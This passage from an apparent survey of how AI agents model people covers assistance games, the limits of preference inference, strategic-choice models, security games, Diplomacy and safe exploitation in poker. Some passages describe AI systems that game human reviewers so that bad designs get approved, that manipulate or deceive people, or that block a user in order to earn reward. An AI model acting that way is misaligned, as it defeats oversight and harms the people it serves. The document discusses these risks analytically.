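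Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Each block correctly placed or removed earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. It had to learn both to predict the house and to act on the prediction at once, and its early guesses mostly lost points. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network uses the history to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate the results of possible actions, and the network's policy learns to imitate the search. The table gives averages over 1,000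 games with a simulated person and houses the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the policy act alone, so the finished assistant doesn't need to consult its predictions to act. The explicit model was useful because the policy learned from a search that relied on it.

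The assistant also needed a good simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. The two that maximised reward, one of them an approximation to Boltzmann choice, were the worst at predicting real people's actions. They also built too fast, finishing about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a hybrid that searches for good actions but stays close to the imitated behaviour. It predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation and built at roughly human speed.

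In a study with real people, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, the imitator's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, often removing the other misplaced blocks after a participant broke one or two.

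The study did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply to this game. Participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house while they built, so their goal was exact and never changed. People who ask an assistant for help with an essay or a career decision rarely have such an exact and fixed goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions and a hidden description of the user's task as θ. One model would play the user, and another, which can see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports similar experiments, in which small assistant models improved after training in conversations with simulated users. But the rewards came from a judge that rated each reply based on the conversation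 so far, or from the simulated user's reaction. This is closer to rewarding approval than to rewarding success at a hidden task.

### Helping a person who knows they are being watched

Ordinary inverse planning assumes that the person acts as if alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this assumption can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, X or Y, and two blocks are already in place. If the goal is X, the next block has to go at the side. If the goal is Y, the two remaining blocks go at the side and on top, in either order.

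Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for X. The person wants X and places a block at the side. Someone building X alone would always do this, and someone building Y alone would do it half the time, so the robot raises its probability for X only to 0.4. Y is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top, which completes Y. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot adds the side block and again completes Y. The person therefore cannot get X, and the same is true for any initial probability of X below one third. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because the calculation already assumes that the person never makes mistakes.

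The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted Y would do better to start with the top block, because that would leave the robot in no doubt. Starting with a block at the side is therefore strong evidence for X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where each goal has an action that can single it out, one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies, so further levels of nesting cannot improve the result.

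Other researchers have objected that such a robot will misread people who are not trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more readily to people's actions than an ordinary goal-inferring robot does, and so gives them more control even when its model of them is wrong. In the example, though, someone who wanted Y but happened to start at the side would get X.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study pairs that interact repeatedly, with a goal that may change each round. They give efficient algorithms for both sides whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory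 is false.

The assistant in this result has no explicit model of the person. It sees the reward after every round and can use any sufficiently adaptive learning rule. The person has the harder task of computing a plan for both sides and changing it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Real people don't follow such an algorithm, so the guarantee does not apply directly to them.

### Preferences and biases

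All these methods assume some link between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal this link. The paper describes a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy.

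For every reward function there is a planner that produces exactly the observed policy. Suppose a student buys Korean food every day. He may love it and choose well, hate it and systematically choose what he likes least, or have no preferences and be built to walk to that truck. All three explanations fit every lunch he will ever buy, so more observations cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the complete policy. Even then, the observer can't rule out a reward function under which its attempt to help does at least half as badly as the worst possible attempt.

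Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, but that does not work here. A program that reproduces the person's behaviour becomes a complete explanation with the addition of a line such as "whatever they do is what they want". No explanation can be much shorter than this, because each has to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, since it has to describe the person's actual biases. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also gives an explanation of about the same length as the realistic one, in which the person wants the opposite. (The argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer happened to be shortest.)

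An agent can still predict people despite this result. The three explanations of the student's lunches make the same forecast, so an agent that only needs a forecast can use any of them. A self-driving car predicting whether another driver will brake is in the same position. An assistant has to choose among the explanations, because it may take actions the person never would, such as ordering a different lunch on the student's behalf.

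Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add assumptions that observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions. Boltzmann choice with a positive β is one, and it rules out the interpretation that the student hates Korean food. But it treats mistakes as random, whereas people make the same ones repeatedly. If someone oversleeps every morning and misses breakfast, an agent using a Boltzmann model will infer that they don't care much for breakfast.

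Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely hard to carry out, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A designer who accepts such an assumption still has to ask how accurate it must be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that a small bias in behaviour, if chosen adversarially, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The fork example shows how this can happen. At β = 1, someone who goes left 99 percent of the time appears to value the left path 4.6 more than the right, and someone who goes left 99.99 percent of the time appears to value it 9.2 more. The inferred value doubles when behaviour changes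 by about one percentage point. Between 10 and 90 percent, a change of one point moves the inferred value by only about 0.1.

Hong and Bhatia also find that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model reliably improves the inference. They tested their results with simulated and human data.

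*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. Some biases even made inference easier when the robot knew about them. In one case, a short-sighted person can see only the nearer of two rewards and heads for it. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearer reward is at least almost as good as the farther one.

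A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot treats the person's choice as the strongest possible evidence against their true reward and becomes more confident in the opposite one. Other mistakes about the options do much less damage, so a designer who is unsure may be able to err in the safer direction.

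### Building systems without models of people

These criticisms can be read as reasons to build better models of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued that AI safety researchers should also develop systems that work without such models. They were concerned with very capable AI systems, and their main argument was about checking a system's work.

Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and human reviewers decide whether to build it. 10 percent of the possible designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design then has an even chance of being good. If the system uses a model of the reviewers to make bad designs look good, so that they approve 90 percent of those too, the chance falls to 10 percent, the same as without any review. *Thoughts on Human Models* compares this to a student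 who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the score a worse measure of how well they know the subject. A system without a model of people would still face some pressure to make its designs look good, because developers will keep adjusting it until its output satisfies them, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect the effect to be weaker.

They also worry about manipulation. To deceive people, a system would need a model that predicts how they will respond to each action, so a fairly small design error could turn a helpful system into a manipulative one. Laidlaw and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they rewarded a PPO assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. Mistakes could also be worse in a system that represents human values in detail.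 If a programming error reversed the sign of its objective, it would pursue what people most want to avoid, whereas a puzzle-solving program with the same error would be bad at puzzles. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant set out several difficulties with their own proposal. Most useful tasks are hard to specify without reference to what people want, and explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about. A transit network is for people, so its designer has to predict where they will travel. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. A system that models people may also perform better, which would give developers a strong incentive to build it.

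Another objection is that human oversight is a safety measure, and a system trained on people's comments about its reasoning will learn about those people. Removing everything it could learn about them would remove much of this oversight. Training only on results, such as whether a proof is correct, reveals less about people but makes it harder for them to notice when a system reaches good results by bad means.

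How much a system needs to know about people depends largely on its task. Predicting how proteins fold requires almost no such knowledge, while selling insurance requires a great deal. Developers can therefore follow part of Kumar and Garrabrant's advice by giving their most capable systems problems in science and engineering, and still use models of people where a task requires them. Avoiding such models altogether is much harder for systems trained on human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained on human text and video is far more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a computer-generated world.

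## Predicting how people choose in strategic situations

Unlike the student looking for lunch, a driver at a junction or a bidder in an auction has to think about what others will do. Predicting what the driver or bidder will do therefore requires a model of how people predict others. In many experiments, people don't play a Nash equilibrium, which is the simplest assumption, so economists have developed models in which people reason only a few steps ahead, make mistakes, or both.

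### Guessing two thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because if the average were any higher, somebody would do better by choosing a lower number.

The level-k model assumes that people stop partway through this reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 players and picks 22, a level-3 player picks 15, and in general a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. Nested planning uses similar levels to build an agent, while the level-k model uses them as a hypothesis about people.

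In the first round, the 67 participants chose 36.7 on average, so the best choice was about 24.5. Nobody chose the equilibrium, 0. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 (level 1) or 22 (level 2), and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. An agent that chose the equilibrium would have missed the target by 24.5, while a level-2 agent would have missed it by about 2.

The groups played four rounds, and their choices fell each time because the reference point fell, not because people reasoned more deeply. In the first round, about a quarter of the choices were already close to 22, two steps below the reference point of 50. In each later round, the reference point was the previous round's average, and the most common choice was still about two steps below it. Nagel found a simpler rule that fitted about 73 percent of the changes: people who had aimed too high relative to the reference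 point aimed lower next time, and vice versa.

In the level-k model, reasoning further can make a player do worse. A level-10 player expects everyone else to be at level 9 and picks 0.9. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) instead assumes that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, where τ is the average level.

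With τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. A level-2 player thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7. A level-3 player picks 23.9, and choices at higher levels approach 22.3. The model predicts an overall average of 33.5, so the winning number is also 22.3.

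### How deeply people reason

Across 24 data sets from the guessing game, Camerer and colleagues found a median τ of 1.61, and they suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value for other games. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, and estimated τ at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half as large.

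This may be partly because the cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players above level 0 make no errors, so a careful player's mistake counts as evidence that the player is at level 0. Wright and Leyton-Brown also fitted a model in which players at every level above 0 make mistakes. It put 32 percent of people at level 0, 42 percent at level 1 and 26 percent at level 2, for an average level of 0.94.

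People may be able to reason at a higher level than their choices show. Someone who picks 33 may see the argument for 0 but doubt that the others do. Levels also vary between people and with practice. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked people which strategies they would use in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and which they expected others to use. They classified a substantial fraction as level 1 or 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels.

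### Mistakes that affect everyone's choices

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, take the opposite approach to the cognitive hierarchy. Their players have correct beliefs about each other but do not always choose the best action. In the most common version of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), player i chooses action a with probability

Pᵢ(a) = exp(λ uᵢ(a, P₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ uᵢ(a′, P₋ᵢ))

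Here uᵢ(a, P₋ᵢ) is the expected payoff of action a when the others choose with probabilities P₋ᵢ, and the sum runs over all of i's actions a′. The formula is Boltzmann choice with λ in place of β. When one person chooses alone, the values of the actions are fixed, so the formula gives the choice probabilities directly. In a game, the values of each player's actions depend on the other players' probabilities, which come from the same formula. A QRE is a set of probabilities that satisfies the formula for every player at once.

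In the stag hunt with λ = 1, a hunter who expects the other to choose by coin toss values the stag at 2 and the hare at 3, and so goes for the stag with probability 0.27. If the other hunter foresees this, they value the stag at only 1.08 and go for it with probability 0.13. Repeating the calculation brings the probability down to 0.06 for both hunters, where each hunter's belief about the other matches how the other behaves. With λ = 5, there is also a QRE in which both go for the stag 99 percent of the time, so the model doesn't always predict a single equilibrium.

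QRE can explain patterns that Nash equilibrium misses. Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher wins 9 coins instead of 1 when both show heads. In the Nash equilibrium, only the mismatcher's behaviour changes. The matcher still shows heads half the time, because anything else would give the mismatcher a way to profit. In the QRE with λ = 1, the matcher shows heads 76 percent of the time. Real players also favour the action with the larger prize. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) raised one of a player's payoffs in such a game from 80 to 320, and the share of people choosing the action with that payoff rose from 48 to 96 percent.

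A good fit to observed behaviour can be weak evidence for quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that any behaviour in any game matches some QRE if different actions may have different kinds of error. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that virtually all applications use the same, independent kind of error for every action. With that restriction, QRE gives testable predictions, such as that people will choose the better of two actions at least half the time.

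The formula's predictions also depend on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, but with the same λ the formula then predicts far fewer mistakes. A λ fitted to payoffs in cents is therefore wrong for the same payoffs in dollars.

### Comparing the models with human play

Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to some of their 142 games and tested it on the rest. In 82 percent of the games, people took actions to which every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero, so Nash equilibrium had to be modified before it could be compared with the other models. The researchers added the assumption that players sometimes choose at random, and in the best fit this noise made up well over half of the prediction.

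Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, which model limited reasoning, predicted better than QRE, which models errors, on the pooled data but worse in several of the individual experiments. The best of the established models was quantal level-k, which combines the two ideas by having players reason to level 0, 1 or 2 and respond with Boltzmann choice. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a version that predicted even better with only two parameters, an average level and the Boltzmann parameter λ.

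These models leave some of people's behaviour unexplained, and neural networks can be used to estimate roughly how much. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-by-two games. They trained a network to predict the choices directly from the payoffs, then scored other models on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and the network gets 100.

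| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24 |
| Level-1 reasoning with errors and risk aversion | 82 |
| Level-2 reasoning, with a network setting the amount of error for each game | 96 |
| The same, with the network also setting the levels | 97 |

Most of the gap between 82 and 100 closes once the amount of error can differ between games. People make more mistakes in harder games, and Zhu and colleagues identified features that make a game hard, such as unequal payoffs and needing many steps to reach equilibrium. People also took longer over games with these features and felt less sure of their answers. A designer who fits a single λ to easy games will therefore predict people's choices in hard games too confidently. The participants got no feedback between games, so the scores apply to first encounters with a game.

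A network that predicts people's choices well may have learned to reason strategically. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate prediction requires such reasoning. They adapted GameNet, the leading network for one-shot games, into a network that first compresses both players' payoffs for each outcome into a single number. They proved that such a network cannot both work out what the other player will do and respond to it.

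On 366 games, this restricted network alone predicted worse than a two-parameter model. When D'Eon and colleagues added one explicit level of players who respond to the network's predictions, the combined model predicted as well as GameNet. Adding two or three levels made the predictions worse, possibly because the model had become flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data.

In this combination, the network describes level-0 behavior, which was random in most earlier models. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) showed that replacing random choice with simple rules of thumb improved every model of this kind it tested. In the stag hunt, where level-0 behavior determines what every higher level does, a level-0 player who seeks the largest possible payoff hunts stag, and one who avoids the worst possible payoff hunts hare.

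### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur to predict human choices in many kinds of psychology experiments, not only games (*Centaur*, 2024; journal version 2025). They fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, each written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it also generalised to experiments with new cover stories or a changed structure.

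Critics objected to the researchers' description of Centaur as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes, so matching human answers does not show that Centaur thinks as people do.

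An agent that needs only a forecast can use a model that doesn't explain the behaviour it predicts, as in the example of the student's lunches. The lack of a mechanism becomes a practical problem when the agent creates situations unlike any in the training data. A designer can at least work out from a quantal level-k model how a change in payoffs should change behaviour, but can judge Centaur only by its record on new tasks.

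### Patrols against attackers who make mistakes

In a security game, a defender has too few patrols to guard every target and chooses how often to guard each one. An attacker learns these frequencies and picks a target. The standard solution assumes that the attacker never errs, which can be dangerous.

Suppose one patrol has to cover a power station and a warehouse. The attacker gains 5 from attacking either target if it is unguarded and nothing if caught. A successful attack costs the defender 20 at the power station and 1 at the warehouse. If the patrol spends 51 percent of its time at the power station, a perfectly rational attacker chooses the warehouse, which the defender prefers. But the attacker's expected gain is almost the same at both targets, so a slightly careless attacker chooses the power station nearly half the time. The table gives the defender's average loss for three patrol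 plans.

| Time at the power station | Attacker never errs | Attacker errs (λ = 1) | Attacker picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 4.92 | 5.16 |
| 86% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.83 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

To the nearest percent, the 86 percent plan is the best response to an attacker with λ = 1. The 95 percent plan minimises the worst possible loss and doesn't require a model of the attacker. Modelling the attacker's errors gains little over that plan here, and loses more if the attacker is more erratic than the model assumes.

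According to *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), the best algorithm until 2013 was MATCH, which limits how much the defender loses when the attacker makes a poor choice, without modelling how people err. Quantal-response models caught up when researchers stopped assuming that attackers calculate expected values. The newer version assumes that attackers judge each target by a weighted sum of its patrol frequency, reward and penalty, with the weights fitted to human choices.

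Thanh Nguyen and colleagues tested this version in 2013 with 547 people playing more than 11,000 games, and it protected the targets better than MATCH. Security experts playing the attacker chose more rationally than workers recruited online, and the advantage over MATCH was smaller against them.

*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) later used part of that data to test how a designer should train such a model. It compared a model trained to predict attacks accurately with one trained to maximize the defender's payoff. Training for accuracy ignores whether an error changes where the patrols go. The payoff-trained model usually protected the targets better, by up to 33 percent in games with eight targets, but it did worse when trained on fewer than ten games.

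There is less evidence from the field. In 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a quantal-response model of attackers to schedule patrols in the port of Boston, but attacks on ports are too rare to judge the schedule by how many occur. Poaching is common enough to measure, and in field tests in Uganda, rangers found more snares in areas that a learned model rated as risky than in areas it rated as safe. This supports the model's forecasts, but the tests did not compare the resulting patrols with a worst-case plan.

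### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They write their moves in secret and reveal them together, and a player without allies rarely does well. In the full game, players negotiate before each turn, while the "no-press" version allows no messages.

Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including people it never trained against, if the two sides have equal chances. This guarantee doesn't extend to Diplomacy, which has seven players. Copies of one program can settle on conventions for whom to support and when to attack that people don't share. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports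 that a program called DORA did better against human-like agents when its training started from a policy imitated from people than when it started from scratch.

Imitation alone is not enough either, since policies trained only to copy people tend to play worse than the people they copy. The piKL method combines imitation with planning. It starts from an imitated policy τ, the "anchor", and looks for the policy π that maximises

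expected reward − w × KL(π ‖ τ)

The second term is a weight w times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from the anchor τ. If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a against the other players' predicted moves, the best π gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/w). This is Boltzmann choice with each exponential multiplied by the action's anchor probability. When the anchor is uniform, it reduces to the quantal response formula with λ = 1/w.

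piKL departs from human habits only where the gain is large enough relative to w. For example, suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, but B is worth 0.2 more. piKL chooses B 12 percent of the time with w = 1, 45 percent with w = 0.1, and almost 100 percent with w = 0.01.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy. With w = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitated policy and scored much higher in play. With w = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than planning without an anchor and predicted human moves about 6 percent more accurately.

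The 2022 program Diplodocus treats w as unknown, much as type-based reasoning treats an agent's type. It assumes that other players may be anywhere between close imitators and strong planners, and it chooses its own moves using a low w. In a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

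Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy. It used piKL to predict each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, chose its own moves in response, and used a language model to write messages that fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

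In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people to study where this strength came from. Cicero usually won, mainly through its choice of moves, but it was worse than people at persuasion and deception.

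## Acting on a model that may be wrong

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, choosing evenly at random scores 0 on average against anyone. Suppose an agent's model predicts that the other agent will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25. If the other agent switches to always playing scissors, this policy loses every round. Best responses are often fragile like this because they are chosen to maximise the payoff if the forecast is right, without considering the payoff if it is wrong.

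The agent can limit the damage by playing paper with probability w and the even mix otherwise. It then earns 0.25w if the model is right and loses at most w if it is wrong. With w = 1/3, these amounts are 0.083 and 0.333. Both are proportional to w, so this kind of mixing never improves the ratio of gain to risk.

If the agent instead plays rock a third of the time, paper two thirds and scissors never, it earns 0.167 when the model is right, twice as much as with the first mixture, and still loses at most 0.333. It earns more because it never plays scissors, which loses to the rock that the model predicts. It still plays rock sometimes in case the other agent switches to scissors.

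### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general method for finding such policies. The method is to solve a modified game in which the other agent has to follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. The agent doesn't know which of these the other agent is doing. The agent's equilibrium policy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. In the example above, this is the even mix if p is below 2/3, the mixture of rock and paper if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and paper every time if p is higher.

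A policy's exploitability is the most it can lose, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent that knows the policy. Johanson and colleagues proved that, in two-player zero-sum games, a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable. If such a policy earned more against the model, it would do better than the restricted response in the modified game, because it would earn more whenever the other agent followed the model and at least as much when that agent played freely. But the restricted response is already the best policy in that game.

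They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modeled each of seven poker programs by counting its actions, typically over 5 million hands, then computed a best response and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100. The table shows five of the seven cases. The units are thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. The averages cover all seven programs and an eighth that plays close to equilibrium.

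| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so the restricted responses did about as well overall and won more when the model matched the opponent. Even a small error in the model hurt the best responses. S1399 and another program, S1239, differ only in how long their designers ran the equilibrium solver. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 won 106. The restricted responses to the same two programs won 105 and 111 against S1239.

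The limit of 100 applies to a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. The full game has about 10¹⁸ states, too many for the researchers to compute a policy's exploitability exactly in 2007. Johanson and Bowling's later method, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, sets p separately for each situation, so that the agent can rely on its model more where it has more observations.

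Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add a check before play. Their program accepts that an opponent has a tendency only when the evidence puts it more than 10 percentage points away from equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. It computes a restricted response to this model and calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response. If that amount exceeds a fixed budget, the program tries a lower p. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss per hand above the budget.

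In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46 percent of the best response's gain against one opponent and was 6 percent as exploitable. Mixing a best response with equilibrium play, using the same model and the same p, exceeded the budget 13.6 times over. The exact check is possible only in games small enough to search completely.

### Building the model during a match

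An agent that meets a new opponent does not have millions of that opponent's past hands to learn from. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) presents Deviation-Based Best Response for this case. This is the poker program mentioned earlier, whose model starts at equilibrium and shifts towards the observed frequencies. For the first 1,000 hands, it plays close to equilibrium while it counts the opponent's actions. It then plays a best response to its model, and updates the model and the response every 50 hands.

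The counts show how often the opponent raises but not which cards it holds. If an equilibrium player would raise with half its hands in some situation but the opponent raises with only 30 percent, the program assumes that these are its strongest 30 percent. This is a cautious guess, because a player who raises with its strongest hands is harder to exploit than one who raises at random.

In matches of 3,000 hands, each replayed with the positions switched, the program won 1.16 small bets per hand from a competition entrant called Dr. Sahbak, compared with 0.67 for near-equilibrium play. Against another entrant, GUS2, the figures were 0.81 and 0.64. Ganzfried and Sandholm had picked the entrants with the worst competition results, expecting modelling to help most against them.

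The program's winnings initially fell when it started to exploit GUS2 and an opponent that always raised. Near-equilibrium play had rarely led to certain betting sequences, so the model still predicted equilibrium play after them. In one hand, the program bluffed with a very weak hand because its model predicted that the opponent would fold weak hands, but the opponent kept raising.

Deviation-Based Best Response has no worst-case guarantee. An opponent could play badly on purpose until the program adopts a policy that the opponent knows how to beat. Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest monitoring the win rate and returning to equilibrium play if it is too low, but by then the program may already have lost a lot.

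### Risking only what the other agent has given away

In a 2011 paper, Ganzfried and Sandholm argued that an agent can't avoid this trap by risking only its winnings so far, because those winnings may be luck. If the other agent has been playing an equilibrium, an agent that starts taking risks whenever it is ahead can expect to lose overall. They concluded that no agent can deviate from equilibrium to exploit another and still guarantee the value of the game, which is the average payoff that equilibrium play secures.

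Ganzfried and Sandholm later disproved their own claim. Their *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) introduced algorithms that count the other agent's mistakes instead of the winnings. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how these algorithms work. A mistake counts as a "gift" if it earns the other agent less than that agent could have got against the first agent's equilibrium policy. The first agent adds each gift to a running balance, and in each round it may play any policy whose exploitability is no higher than the balance.

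Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because all three actions do equally well against the even mix. The agent in the opening example therefore cannot exploit a rock-heavy player without risk. Now suppose the other agent has a fourth action, fumble, which loses to everything. If it fumbles once while the agent is mixing evenly, the agent's balance rises to 1, which is enough to play paper for a round. If the other agent plays rock in that round, the balance rises to 2. If it plays scissors, the balance falls to 0 and the agent goes back to the even mix.

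To leave out luck, the agent averages over its own random choices when it updates the balance. If it mixes evenly and happens to beat scissors with rock, it wins 1 but its balance does not change. In poker, it also assumes the other agent would have played as well as possible in every situation that did not come up. The agent never risks more than its balance, so the balance never becomes negative. Over any number of rounds, its expected total is at least what equilibrium play guarantees, even against an opponent that deliberately teaches it a false model.

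Jeary and Turrini tested a version of this algorithm in a six-card form of Kuhn poker, a simple game in which each player gets one card. The first player is at a disadvantage, and equilibrium play guarantees only that it loses no more than 0.061 per hand on average. Against an opponent that acted at random, equilibrium play earned 0.141 per hand and safe exploitation earned 0.270. A second opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for the other 900. Safe exploitation still did slightly better, losing 0.035 per hand compared with 0.041. Against an opponent that stayed close to equilibrium, it improved on equilibrium play by less than 0.002 per hand.

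These algorithms require an exact equilibrium, which designers of programs for large games seldom have. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's initial policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* likewise treats the usual standard as too strict for policies that are already exploitable.

An agent that accepts a lower guaranteed payoff can risk more on its model of the opponent. Jeary and Turrini's program won 0.481 per hand against the random opponent when it started from a crude policy designed for three cards, which had a worst case of −0.098. This was much more than it won when it started from the equilibrium.

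*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, by Wang, Boularias and colleagues, gives a guarantee that depends on the model. Their agent keeps a set of policies that very probably includes the other agent's real one, and with high probability its own expected payoff is above the worst-case value.

### Why zero-sum programs can do without a model

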